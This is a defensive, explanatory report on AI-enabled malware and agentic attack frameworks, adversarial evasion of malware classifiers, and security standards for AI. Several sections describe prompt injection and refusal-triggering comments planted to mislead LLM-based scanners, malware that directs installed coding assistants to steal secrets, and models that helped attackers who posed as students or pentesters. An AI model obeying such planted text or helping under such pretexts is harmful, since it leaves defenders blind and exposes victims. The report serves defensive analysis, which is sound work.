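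On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other organisations. Some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as administrator rights, in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on the attacker systems the FBI examined. These models cost little, and the FBI saw no sign that they refused requests framed as penetration testing.

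Most attempts seem to fail. In October 2026, attackers used ARTEX in a compromise of the software company ConnectWise. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that the attackers tried to log in to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments. The security company Huntress found that they had compromised at least 162 of these, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. In another campaign, a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The true numbers may be higher. An attacker can also accept a low success rate when software makes the attempts.

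The damage can still be substantial. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly using ARTEX. The thieves took about 8.2 million records. Autumn-27, who denied involvement in any attack, withdrew the original version of ARTEX on 8 October 2026, but copies and a commercial edition are still available.

Whether ARTEX counts as malware is debatable. Most definitions of malware in NIST's glossary depend on a program's purpose, and the same copy of ARTEX can be used for authorised testing or for theft. PentAGI, another open-source testing tool, raises the same problem. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that one attacker used a modified version of PentAGI to scan many organisations in Asia between late August and early October 2026.

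### What ran without a human

In September 2026, Google said that it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, but its report included a case that came close. Attackers broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the AI managed the scanning, fixed problems as they came up and switched between internet addresses without manual help. People had made the first break-in and written the agents' instructions.

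Two months later, Google reported that attackers had for the first time automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws without a human in the loop. Its analysts had found an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* and NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* set out the steps that it automated:

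1. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after their developers announced a security update.
2. It analysed the differences to work out which flaw the update had fixed.
3. It wrote an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in.
4. It launched the exploit against systems that might not have installed the update.

This approach suits a language model because the update narrows the search. Suppose an application has 500,000 lines of code and an update changes 40 of them. The flaw it fixes is probably in or near those 40 lines, and the release notes may describe it, whereas finding an unknown flaw would mean searching all 500,000 lines.

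The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an attack, such as guessing passwords and installing webshells (small programs for controlling a hacked website). Neither account shows that exploit_agent ran these later stages by itself. A person set it up, supplied the keys and, according to a comment in a configuration file, regarded it as a pilot.

The September and November findings are compatible. The September report covered the second quarter of 2026, and the November report covered the quarter before its publication. The November finding is also only about how attackers get into a system, not a whole intrusion from choosing a victim to profiting from the theft. Google announced it under the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which overstates the evidence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months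 Away, Google Warns*, the report predicts that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks will emerge within three to six months.

### How common AI-enabled malware is

The most detailed count comes from Unit 42. It collected 405 samples of malware with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from computers running security software from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. It found 12 of them, or 3%. Unit 42 concludes that most AI-enabled malware consists of research prototypes, tests of security products, and ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Many of the prototypes could not have worked as real attacks. Some ransomware, for example, demanded payment to a Bitcoin address that nobody can withdraw money from.

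Even the 12 are mostly weak examples of AI-enabled malware. Eight of the files in Unit 42's list are versions of FunkSec, although its text gives the number as seven. Another is a fake recipe app with hidden malware. Unit 42 included one file only because it arrived alongside lures that used AI brands. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as querying a model while running.

The number of samples also differs from the number of victims. The recipe app alone appeared at more than 50 organisations and triggered over 9,600 alerts, though the company says its software blocked the app every time.

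The study's 3% figure is a poor estimate for late 2026. Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025. They end before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG and more than a year before the release of ARTEX. The records also come from one company's customers, who may be better protected than most.

The method would miss some malware no matter when it was used. Unit 42 identified each sample by its hash. If a program like PROMPTFLUX rewrote itself on every machine, each copy would have a new hash, and a search for the original hash would not find the copies. The 405 samples also include only malware that someone had already connected with AI. If an author wrote malware with a chatbot and removed the comments, that malware would not be in the collection.

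Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA para decidir* (2026) gives a more recent count of malware with AI built in. Fetterman expected dozens of documented families but found nine, several of them researchers' prototypes. Months of searching turned up 20 more samples that nobody had reported publicly.

Google's reports give a very different impression. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that all attackers can be assumed to use AI "in some capacity". Google gets its evidence from investigating break-ins, tracking known groups and seeing what people ask Gemini to do. An attacker who uses Gemini to translate a fraudulent email therefore counts as using AI, even though the victim receives no AI-enabled file.

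| Source of the figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | AI-related malware samples found on customers' computers, December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 of 405 |
| Infobae | Documented malware families with AI built in, as of September 2026 | 9, plus 20 unreported samples |
| Shivam | Computers that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, as of November 2026 | 2,557 |
| ITPro | Attackers who use AI for any purpose | Assumed to be all |

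All four can be right at once. For example, 100 criminal groups might all use chatbots for research and fraudulent emails. Thirty might also have a model write some of their code, ten might run agents against their targets, and one might deploy malware that queries a model from the victim's computer. A search of victims' computers for such malware would find only that one group's, even though all 100 use AI.

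Both companies also sell security products. Unit 42's finding supports its claim that existing products stop AI-enabled malware, and Google's announcement of autonomous attacks promotes its own AI-based defences. This does not make either finding wrong, but each company has emphasised the measure that suits it.

The best-supported finding is that malware that queries a model while running remains rare. It has become more varied since 2025. Besides LAMEHUG, Cisco Talos has seen an AI-integrated command-and-control framework called NIK C2 in real use. Nobody has a reliable count of AI-written malware. Attacks by agents seem to be growing fastest. The table's count of 2,557 computers probably includes some legitimate testers and omits systems hidden behind firewalls, but ARTEX had existed for only about four months.

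### What a model adds for the attacker

Speed is the best-documented advantage AI gives attackers. An intrusion that takes three hours can finish before the victim's staff have agreed on a response, and one small group can run several at once. Google counted nearly twice as many newly disclosed flaws and exploits in August 2026 as in January. The number of previously unknown flaws that attackers were already exploiting rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. AI probably contributed to these increases, but the figures do not separate its effect from other causes, and defenders also use AI to find flaws.

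A model can also produce a different program for every victim, which makes signature-based detection less effective. The advantage is limited because ransomware still has to encrypt files, no matter how the model writes the code. Unit 42 reports that none of its samples needed a new method of detection.

Malware that gets its instructions from commercial models has no command-and-control server for defenders to find and block. It sends traffic to the same addresses that employees use for AI at work, and few companies could block all of those addresses. This advantage is only partial if the malware also has to send stolen data somewhere, as CLOSEDQUORUM does through Discord.

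Fetterman also describes "effort displacement", in which software takes over a whole phase of an attack. For example, a program that chooses its own next step can work on 500 infected computers at once without supervision, whereas a person controlling them by hand can attend to only a few at a time.

The FBI says ARTEX lets attackers with minimal expertise run complex operations, while Cisco Talos found that novices get poor results with AI. They are probably describing different tasks, since running an attack tool that somebody else has built takes much less skill than building a good one with AI.

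### What a model costs the attacker

Malware that depends on a commercial model stops working properly if the provider revokes its key. When every copy contains the same key, revoking it can disable them all. PROMPTSPY's developers planned for this by letting its operators send new keys to infected phones. But the new keys arrive through a command-and-control server, so the malware again has a weak point that defenders already know how to attack.

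Attackers can avoid commercial providers by running an open-weight model themselves, but packing one into malware is difficult. The model that LAMEHUG queries has 32 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 16 gigabytes, about a thousand times the size of CLOSEDQUORUM. A smaller model would fit more easily but make more mistakes. QUIETVAULT, which steals passwords and keys, instead uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. Running an open-weight model is easier for attackers who use agents, because the model can run on a server. ITPro describes a China-linked group that hosted a model on hacked cloud systems during a campaign against US medical facilities.

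Google considers the price of the best models one of the main barriers for attackers, so many steal access. In several cases in 2026, criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts and used their AI services, running up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. Underground shops resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

The provider of a commercial model can see what attackers send to the model. A Google Threat Intelligence Group report describes an Iranian state-backed group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing an encryption key and the address of the group's command-and-control server. This information helped Google disrupt the campaign. Gemini also refused some of the group's requests, but refusals are a weak barrier because attackers in the same report got help by posing as students or as players in a hacking competition.

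Model output is unreliable even when the provider unknowingly serves the attacker. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, an attack that needs ten steps in a row works only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). CLOSEDQUORUM's fixed menu reduces this risk but makes the malware less flexible. Agents can instead read an error message and try again, but every failed attempt leaves traces. Unreliable output also creates work for defenders. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to check them all.

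Defenders can still detect AI-enabled malware by its network traffic. An unrecognised program that contacts four AI providers within a minute looks suspicious, and ARTEX's rapid scans are even more conspicuous. Google expects agents to become stealthier as models improve. For now, the traffic usually leaves evidence that defenders can find, but a company that reviews alerts once a day would see it only after the attacker had gained administrator rights.

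## Malware aimed at AI systems, and AI used to detect malware

A malware detector that learns from examples is an AI decision system, so a malware author can try to manipulate it much as a dishonest loan applicant manipulates a lender's model. But the malware author has the advantage of controlling nearly everything in the file the detector checks.

### How a classifier scores a file

Static detectors examine a file without running it. For an Android app, the detector first lists features such as the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. A trained classifier then turns the list into a score.

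*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors for Windows programs. Some use features that experts chose, such as the functions a program imports and statistics about its bytes. Others feed the raw bytes to a neural network, which finds its own patterns. For most models, the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of harmless programs triggered an alarm. This makes the comparison fairer, but a real product would need a much lower rate. If a company's computers held 100,000 different harmless programs, a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms.

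The simplest classifiers add up a weight for each feature. Suppose an app that steals banking codes can send text messages (weight 2), reads incoming ones (1.5) and downloads code from an unfamiliar address (2.5). Its score is 6, so a detector that blocks anything above 4 stops it. The app's developer then copies in part of a harmless weather app, which adds 15 features with a weight of −0.2 each. The score falls to 3 and the detector accepts the app, which can still do everything it did before.

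### Why attackers add instead of removing

An altered program must still run, whereas an altered photograph only has to look right. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) requires a successful alteration to keep the file executable and preserve its malicious function. Adding data the program never reads or code it never runs is safer than deleting or rewriting code, which can easily break the program.

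Spammers have used a version of this trick for more than 20 years, padding their messages with words common in legitimate email. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber showed that it also worked on an antivirus product from Cylance that relied on a trained model. The researchers added text strings copied from a popular video game to malicious files, and the product accepted most of the files. Cylance then changed the product.

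Gmail uses a small model to identify the type of each attachment and send it to a suitable malware detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file caused this model to send it to the wrong detector 90% of the time. An attacker may therefore get past a good detector by fooling a weaker model in front of it. After the researchers strengthened the model, changing up to 50 bytes worked only 20% of the time. Google now uses the stronger version.

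Ponte and colleagues tested their 30 models against attacks that ranged from changing a few bytes to inserting several megabytes, and on programs collected five years after the training data. Models that used expert-chosen features did best on almost every measure. Most of the deep neural networks did well on programs from the same period as their training data, but either lost accuracy on later ones or failed under small alterations. A buyer who looked only at accuracy at release could therefore pick a model that fails within a few years.

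Developers can also use altered malware for adversarial training. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes generators that automatically modify malicious Windows programs and test whether a classifier still detects them. Developers can add the programs that evade detection to the training data. As with loan records, this protects best against the kinds of changes the developer included.

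### A score that cannot fall

Some certified defences divide a program into chunks, classify each one separately and take a vote. Suppose a malicious program fills 40 chunks and all 40 votes are for "malicious". An attacker could force a tie by overwriting half of the program to change 20 votes, or by inserting 40 chunks of harmless content to add 40 opposing votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports results consistent with this example. The share of files with a guaranteed correct answer fell to zero when the overwritten part reached half the original file size, or when the inserted content equalled the original size. Doubling a file's size is easy for an attacker, so this guarantee is weak against added content.

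Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, instead designed a detector, MalSets, whose score cannot fall when someone adds features to an app. They point out that many neural networks share the weakness of the simple weighted sum, because their first layer also adds up numbers for all the features. MalSets replaces this sum with a maximum. Its score for an app with the set of features S is

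score(S) = g(max φ(s)), with the maximum taken over every feature s in S.

Here φ turns each feature into a list of numbers, and the maximum keeps the largest value in each position. The function g, which combines these values into a score, never decreases when one of them rises. Adding features can't lower any of these maximums, so it can't lower the score. In the banking example, the largest weight is 2.5 before and after the attacker adds the weather app's features, so a rule that blocks anything above 2 would still catch the app.

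Earlier detectors with this property were less accurate because they could not treat anything in a file as evidence that it was harmless. A legitimate messaging app also sends texts, for example, but an ordinary classifier can weigh this against other signs that the app is harmless. Herzog and colleagues cite one earlier design that lost about 13% of its detection rate.

MalSets makes up for this partly by reading the text of every feature, including ones that did not exist when the developers trained it. Most detectors for Android apps use a fixed list of features chosen during training. In the researchers' data, a list of 10,000 features covered a median of 27% of an app's features during the test period. Over 30 months of test data, none of five families of attack got past MalSets, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the model. No other detector in the comparison beat it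 on both unaltered and attacked apps.

The guarantee covers only attackers who add features. Attackers can also delete or disguise features, but Herzog and colleagues exclude those attacks. The guarantee also doesn't help if MalSets misses a piece of malware in the first place. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives a second option, using only features that an attacker would find hard to change.

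### Text written for the model that reads the file

Some security tools use a language model to explain what a suspicious script does. The script's author can influence the model by including text addressed to the model in the script. This works because models can follow instructions in material they were only meant to analyse.

FRUITSHELL is a publicly available script that lets an attacker run commands on a compromised computer. It contains prompts intended to get past security systems that use language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen FRUITSHELL in real operations, but that does not show that the prompts worked.

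Attackers can also exploit a model's refusals. ynet's *גוגל*, an account of Google's September 2026 report, describes a criminal group called UNC6780 or TeamPCP that planted comments in its code about making biological or nuclear weapons. These comments triggered the safety rules of the scanner's model, which refused to process the whole file and left the malicious code unchecked.

Such tricks are easy to copy. Cisco Talos traced one piece of text, meant to suppress analysis by an AI-based sandbox, to a named instructor who taught authorised attack testing. Help Net Security reports that the text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed malicious use. Its spread suggests that attackers think it is worth including, though they may not have tested it.

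### Building analysis tools that resist it

The refusal trick works only if the tool treats a missing answer as a clean result. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* recommends flagging refusals for a person to review, but warns that the delay gives the attacker time. It also advises organisations to keep control of the safety limits on their analysis tools, so that the security team can lift a particular limit when authorised. When Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. Buyers should therefore measure how often a model gives a usable answer.

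A tool can also limit what a persuaded model can do. Suppose a classifier, a sandbox and a language model each score a file from 0 to 100, and the tool uses the highest of the three scores. If the sandbox gives 90, the final score is at least 90, even if text persuades the model to answer 0. This applies the idea behind MalSets to the whole system. The disadvantage is that the model can no longer dismiss false alarms, and dismissing them is one of the main reasons to use it.

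Comments in a script have no effect on what it does, so the tool can delete them before the model reads the rest. It can't delete all text, because a program may use some of it while running. As with the lender's web material, the tool can also analyse the file with and without the suspicious text and send the file to a person if the answers differ. Text addressed to an AI analyst is itself suspicious, since ordinary programs rarely need it. But a security researcher's sample file may contain such text for legitimate reasons, so finding it justifies a closer look, not an automatic block.

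A model that checks files for malware, like any model that reads untrusted text, should not be able to act on what it reads, for instance by releasing a file from quarantine.

### Malware that uses the victim's own AI tools

Programmers increasingly use AI assistants that can read files and run commands on their computers. Malware that reaches such a computer can use the assistant too.

QUIETVAULT steals access tokens for GitHub, where developers store code, and for NPM, a large collection of JavaScript packages. It then prompts AI command-line tools already installed on the machine to search for other secrets, and puts what it finds in a new public GitHub repository. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen this malware in real operations as well. The attacker needs no key from a model provider, and any traffic to the provider comes from a program the security team expects to see on the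 machine.

A North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used the settings of a coding assistant to spread malware. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) describes the attack, which targeted cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. The attackers posed as recruiters, using profile pictures that Google recognised as AI-generated. They led their targets to fake meeting pages and there asked them to run a "diagnostic" script to fix a problem with the meeting.

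The attackers then got into the companies' internal code repositories and changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Anyone who downloaded an affected repository and opened Claude Code in it also downloaded SOMBERMEME, a program that gives an attacker access to a computer. This kind of program is also called a backdoor, but it doesn't involve poisoned training data. According to Google's November 2026 report, as quoted by Hindustan Times, the group also named its GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, to avoid attention.

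Claude Code's settings can specify commands to run when the program starts, and the attackers added one. The attack didn't depend on fooling the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have given no protection. Companies can review changes to settings files as carefully as changes to code, and require approval before the assistant runs a command that a repository introduced.

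According to Google Cloud, signature scanners often miss malicious settings and instruction files because the files are correctly written. Google has a language model read such files and judge what they would do. This can reveal attacks that signatures miss, but the model is reading text an attacker wrote, so it needs the protections described above.

ynet reports that attackers also steal settings files and keys from the AI coding tools Cursor, Devin and Cline. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* links the rapid adoption of AI coding tools to several large software supply chain attacks in 2025 and early 2026.

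### Looking for traces of a model

Malware that queries a model contains the request it sends, the provider's address and a key, all of which defenders can search for. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents CAIRN (Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network), a free tool from Cisco Talos that looks for these traces. It works from metadata, such as text extracted from a file, records of the file's behaviour in a sandbox and the labels antivirus products gave it, so analysts don't have to download or run the malware.

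CAIRN uses up to 24 filters to pick out files to examine. One looks for the addresses of providers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Others look for software that runs a model on the victim's computer, text addressed to AI analysts, or commands for AI agents alongside terms associated with attacks. CAIRN then sorts its findings into three tiers.

| Tier | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file contains traces of AI | A model provider's address |
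| 2 | A combination of traces suggests that an attacker is using them | Text meant to mislead an AI analyst |
| 3 | The file belongs to a known malware family | Traces that match a confirmed, named family |

A first-tier match is weak evidence that a file is malicious, because any harmless chatbot app also contains a provider's address. The tool can also link samples that share a provider, web address or uploader, so one known piece of malware may lead to others by the same author.

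Fetterman's definition of AI-integrated malware is broader than the definition of AI-enabled malware used here, because it includes malware that attacks AI systems or steals access to them. Counts based on the two definitions are therefore not interchangeable. CAIRN's method may also miss malware that a model wrote but that never contacts a model, because the file may contain no prompt, address or key.

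Attackers use an unrelated framework, also called CAIRN, that coordinates AI agents to break into systems, much as ARTEX does. NTN24 reports that attackers used it against US aerospace organisations. A security alert that mentions CAIRN could therefore refer to an intrusion or to a defender's research tool.

### What coding style can reveal

Analysts often have only the style of the code to help them identify malware that a model wrote. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security lists several signs, such as scripts with comments that describe every function in the same format, sometimes with emojis. Malware authors rarely wrote such tidy explanations in the past. Arctic Wolf adds file names derived from the model DeepSeek, markers left over from a model's web searches, and samples that do not run.

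Many of these signs, including comments, disappear when a developer compiles the code (translates it into instructions for the processor). The messages a program writes to its log can survive, and Kaye looks for ones with uniform structure and good spelling. Analysts can reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but only imperfectly, and malware authors often scramble their code deliberately.

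The signs also produce false positives. Careful programmers write tidy comments, and malware authors were copying example code from the internet long before chatbots existed. Even convincing signs may not identify the model. Google did not think Gemini was used to build the exploit with the invented severity score, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026).

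Knowing that a model wrote the code is useful to researchers who track how attackers work, but rarely helps stop an attack. Kaye makes this point by contrasting AI involvement with a malicious file's hash or web address, which a defender can block. More specific signs of AI use, such as the wording of a prompt, tend to stop working when the model changes.

### What behaviour still gives away

None of Unit 42's samples needed a new method of detection, because malware has to do something harmful eventually, whoever wrote it. FunkSec, for example, turns off Windows' built-in antivirus and deletes file backups before demanding payment.

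The fake recipe app in the same study shows how several weak signals can work together. The app had a valid digital signature, so it initially passed static checks. The security software then detected that hardly any other program in the organisation came from the same signer. The file's contents also looked almost perfectly random, which usually means that they are compressed or encrypted. Running the app in a sandbox then confirmed that it was malicious.

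Combining signals also helps against malware that gets its instructions from commercial AI models, such as CLOSEDQUORUM. According to SC Media, Cisco Talos recommends looking for programs that combine suspicious traffic to AI providers with a known malware technique, such as injecting code into another program. Suppose one harmless program in 100 contacts an AI provider and one in 1,000 injects code into another. If the two behaviors are unrelated, one harmless program in 100,000 does both, so an alarm that requires both would rarely flag a harmless program.

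Behaviour-based detection is harder when a trusted program does the damage. A developer might well ask a coding assistant to search a project for passwords left in the code, and QUIETVAULT uses the assistant for a similar search. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam told Infosecurity Magazine that unusual data access and changes in activity volume can expose attackers who use legitimate tools and valid passwords. An assistant that reads every key on a computer shortly before a new public repository appears should stand out, but the keys may already be online by then.

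## What standards and official guidance ask for against manipulation

An organisation that runs an AI decision system, such as one that scores loans or scans files, can consult several official documents on protecting it. A taxonomy names and sorts attacks so that engineers, buyers and auditors mean the same thing by terms such as "poisoning". A baseline standard lists the requirements an organisation must meet to claim that it follows the standard. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls (safeguards such as logging or access limits) to one type of system. A private company doesn't have to follow any of these documents unless a law, a contract or a supervisory authority requires it to.

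### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues divides AI systems into two classes. Predictive systems, such as the lender's scoring model, assign an input to a category or give it a number. Generative systems, such as chatbots, produce new content. Predictive systems still make up most industrial uses of AI. The taxonomy covers poisoning for both classes. It also covers evasion and attacks on privacy for predictive systems, and indirect prompt injection and direct prompting, in which the user is the attacker, for generative systems. The classes can overlap, since a generative model can also do predictive work such as judging whether a review is favourable. A lender that adds a language model to read applicants' websites needs both parts of the taxonomy.

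The 2025 edition added an index, according to NIST, in which each attack has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Other NIST documents use these codes to link a safeguard to the attacks it addresses. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the March 2025 edition appears to be the latest. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated in October 2026, still refers to that edition.

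Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and many defences against it try to clean the data before training. One method trains the model with and without each record, and discards the record if including it lowers accuracy. The fraud ring's loans would probably pass this test, because the borrowers did repay them and adding the records need not make the model less accurate.

Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning that targets only a few decisions "notoriously challenging to defend against". They suggest limiting access to the training data, recording where the data came from, and using differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. This weakens poisoned records but may make the model less accurate. For backdoors, they list the scanners and certified votes described earlier, along with "poison forensics", which traces a bad decision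 back to the training records responsible.

Researchers designed most of these backdoor defences for fixed triggers. The defences also face a theoretical obstacle, because without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, a model ought to learn that people who work for a stable employer tend to repay their loans, but the fraud ring's records look just like those of a stable employer until its members default.

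The poisoning cases documented in the taxonomy all involve systems that kept learning from new data. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after users poisoned it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many slightly different copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that the service would misclassify the family.

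Vassilev and colleagues identify adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have held up against evasion. For indirect prompt injection, their taxonomy lists special training, detectors and filters, along with limits on what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

None of this comes with a general guarantee. The machine-learning algorithms in wide use lack the security proofs that cryptographers have for many of their algorithms under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues therefore describe the design of defences as "inherently ad hoc and fallible". Adding a detector for adversarial examples does not make the problem easier, because detecting one is as hard as classifying it correctly. Results from different papers are often impossible to compare because researchers make different assumptions. SecurityWeek reports that NIST warned there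 is no foolproof way to protect these systems. The taxonomy deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether a system is safe enough to use.

### What the European standard requires

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification in April 2025 and the full European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

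The standard has 13 principles, which cover five phases in the life of an AI system.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Make staff aware of threats to AI<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Make human responsibility possible |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect data, models and other assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
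| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle contains numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an organisation can follow the standard without carrying out any of the recommendations.

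ETSI requires developers who train on public data to "document how they obtained the public training data", where it came from and how they use it. Its stated reason is that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. ETSI recommends, but does not require, recording each page's web address and collection date, which helps a developer check whether a reported attack reached its data.

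The standard also requires organisations to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs", and to repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It does not specify the checks. Developers who offer outside customers a programming interface must protect it against attacks, for example by limiting how fast customers can use the model. Such limits make it harder to copy the model through repeated queries or to poison it quickly.

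The ETSI standard requires every model a developer releases to have been "tested as part of a security assessment process", and the organisation that deploys it must test it again. The standard only recommends using independent testers. It doesn't specify which attacks testers must try or set a maximum success rate for attacks. ETSI gives guidance on assessing compliance in a separate document, TS 104 216.

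ETSI requires the organisation to "log system and user actions", but only recommends analysing the logs for signs of poisoning or unexpected behaviour. A company can therefore meet the monitoring requirement without ever reading its logs.

The broadest provision requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No current system could meet this requirement if it were read literally. According to the standard itself, "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied controls, so an assessor has to decide how much resistance is enough.

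The standard's provision on threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack and how) gives data poisoning and two privacy attacks as examples. It doesn't mention evasion, and indirect prompt injection appears only in the standard's introduction. The general wording about adversarial attacks and inputs covers both, but a team that treats the examples as a checklist would miss them.

### Whether it covers tree-based models

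The scope of ETSI's standard "includes" systems that incorporate deep neural networks, such as generative AI. Credit and fraud models are often boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost, so a lender could argue that the standard is meant only for neural networks.

The definitions, however, are better read as covering tree-based models. They define an AI system as any engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, and a machine learning model as any mathematical construct that makes a prediction from input data. A set of decision trees fits both definitions, and "includes" does not normally mean "is limited to". The only explicit exclusion is for academics who build systems purely for research. A bank that buys a scoring model can remove the doubt by naming the model in the contract.

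### The standard applied to the lender

The lender built and runs its scoring model, so it is both a developer and a system operator under the standard. It is also a data custodian because it controls the loan records. Its loan officers are end-users. Rejected applicants do not clearly fit any of these groups, since ETSI defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI decisions. This is probably a drafting mistake, but read literally, it excludes rejected applicants because the lender's decisions affect them directly.

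Before retraining, the lender has to check the new loan records. The fraud ring's 200 loans would pass a check for duplicates and missing values. If the lender also counted new loans by employer, and a typical small firm appeared two or three times among 10,000 records, one that appeared 200 times would stand out. Either check appears to satisfy the standard, but only the count by employer might catch the ring. ETSI also recommends that organisations be able to restore "a known good state". Once the ring has defaulted, the lender could go back to an earlier model if it kept one from before the ring's first loans.

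The lender has to test its checker on forged pay slips before using it, but the lender chooses the forgeries. The provision about access rates applies to a developer that offers an interface to external customers or collaborators, and a web page where applicants upload documents may not count as such an interface.

The language model that reads applicants' websites can have only the permissions it needs, which do not include sending email. This limits what hidden text can make it do. The standard doesn't mention checking a website's claims against an independent source, so it protects less against false information.

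If the lender downloads a released model, it also has to rerun evaluations on it, although ordinary ones would usually miss a backdoor.

### NIST's control overlays

US federal agencies use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A companion document lists baseline controls for systems at each of three impact levels. NIST is now writing overlays that adapt the controls to five uses of AI: predictive systems, generative assistants, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

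NIST (2026) outlined the overlay for predictive systems in January. NIST matches the attacks in the taxonomy to controls, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to AI. The overlay assumes the organisation has implemented the baseline for moderate-impact systems. A small lender without that baseline would have much to do before the overlay became useful.

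The outline gives two examples, a model that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The owner of the CV screener updates it after interviews and hires. The CV screener is close to the lender's situation because members of the public supply the inputs and some of their files later become training data. Someone hired on a dishonest CV could affect how the model judges later applicants.

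The outline works through 11 controls and lists nearly 50 more for possible inclusion. For "least privilege", which it links to data and model poisoning, it suggests giving each training process its own identity and limiting it to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs. This control would have stopped an outsider with a stolen password from editing the loan records, but not the fraud ring, which created records by taking out loans.

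The outline links four of the 11 controls to evasion: analysing the effects of configuration changes, modelling threats, setting quality metrics, and reusing information about known threats. All four concern how developers work, and none prescribes adversarial training or any other defence within the model. NIST may add input validation and penetration testing, among other controls.

The control on quality metrics comes closest to setting a pass mark. The metrics can serve as benchmarks for resistance to known attacks, and an organisation is expected not to deploy a model that fails them. But the organisation chooses the metrics, so a lender could require its forgery checker to stop 95% of adaptive attacks or only 95% of blurred scans.

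Some of the outline's links between controls and attacks need improvement. For example, it describes real-time monitoring as a way to catch poisoning and evasion, but lists only the code for model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it.

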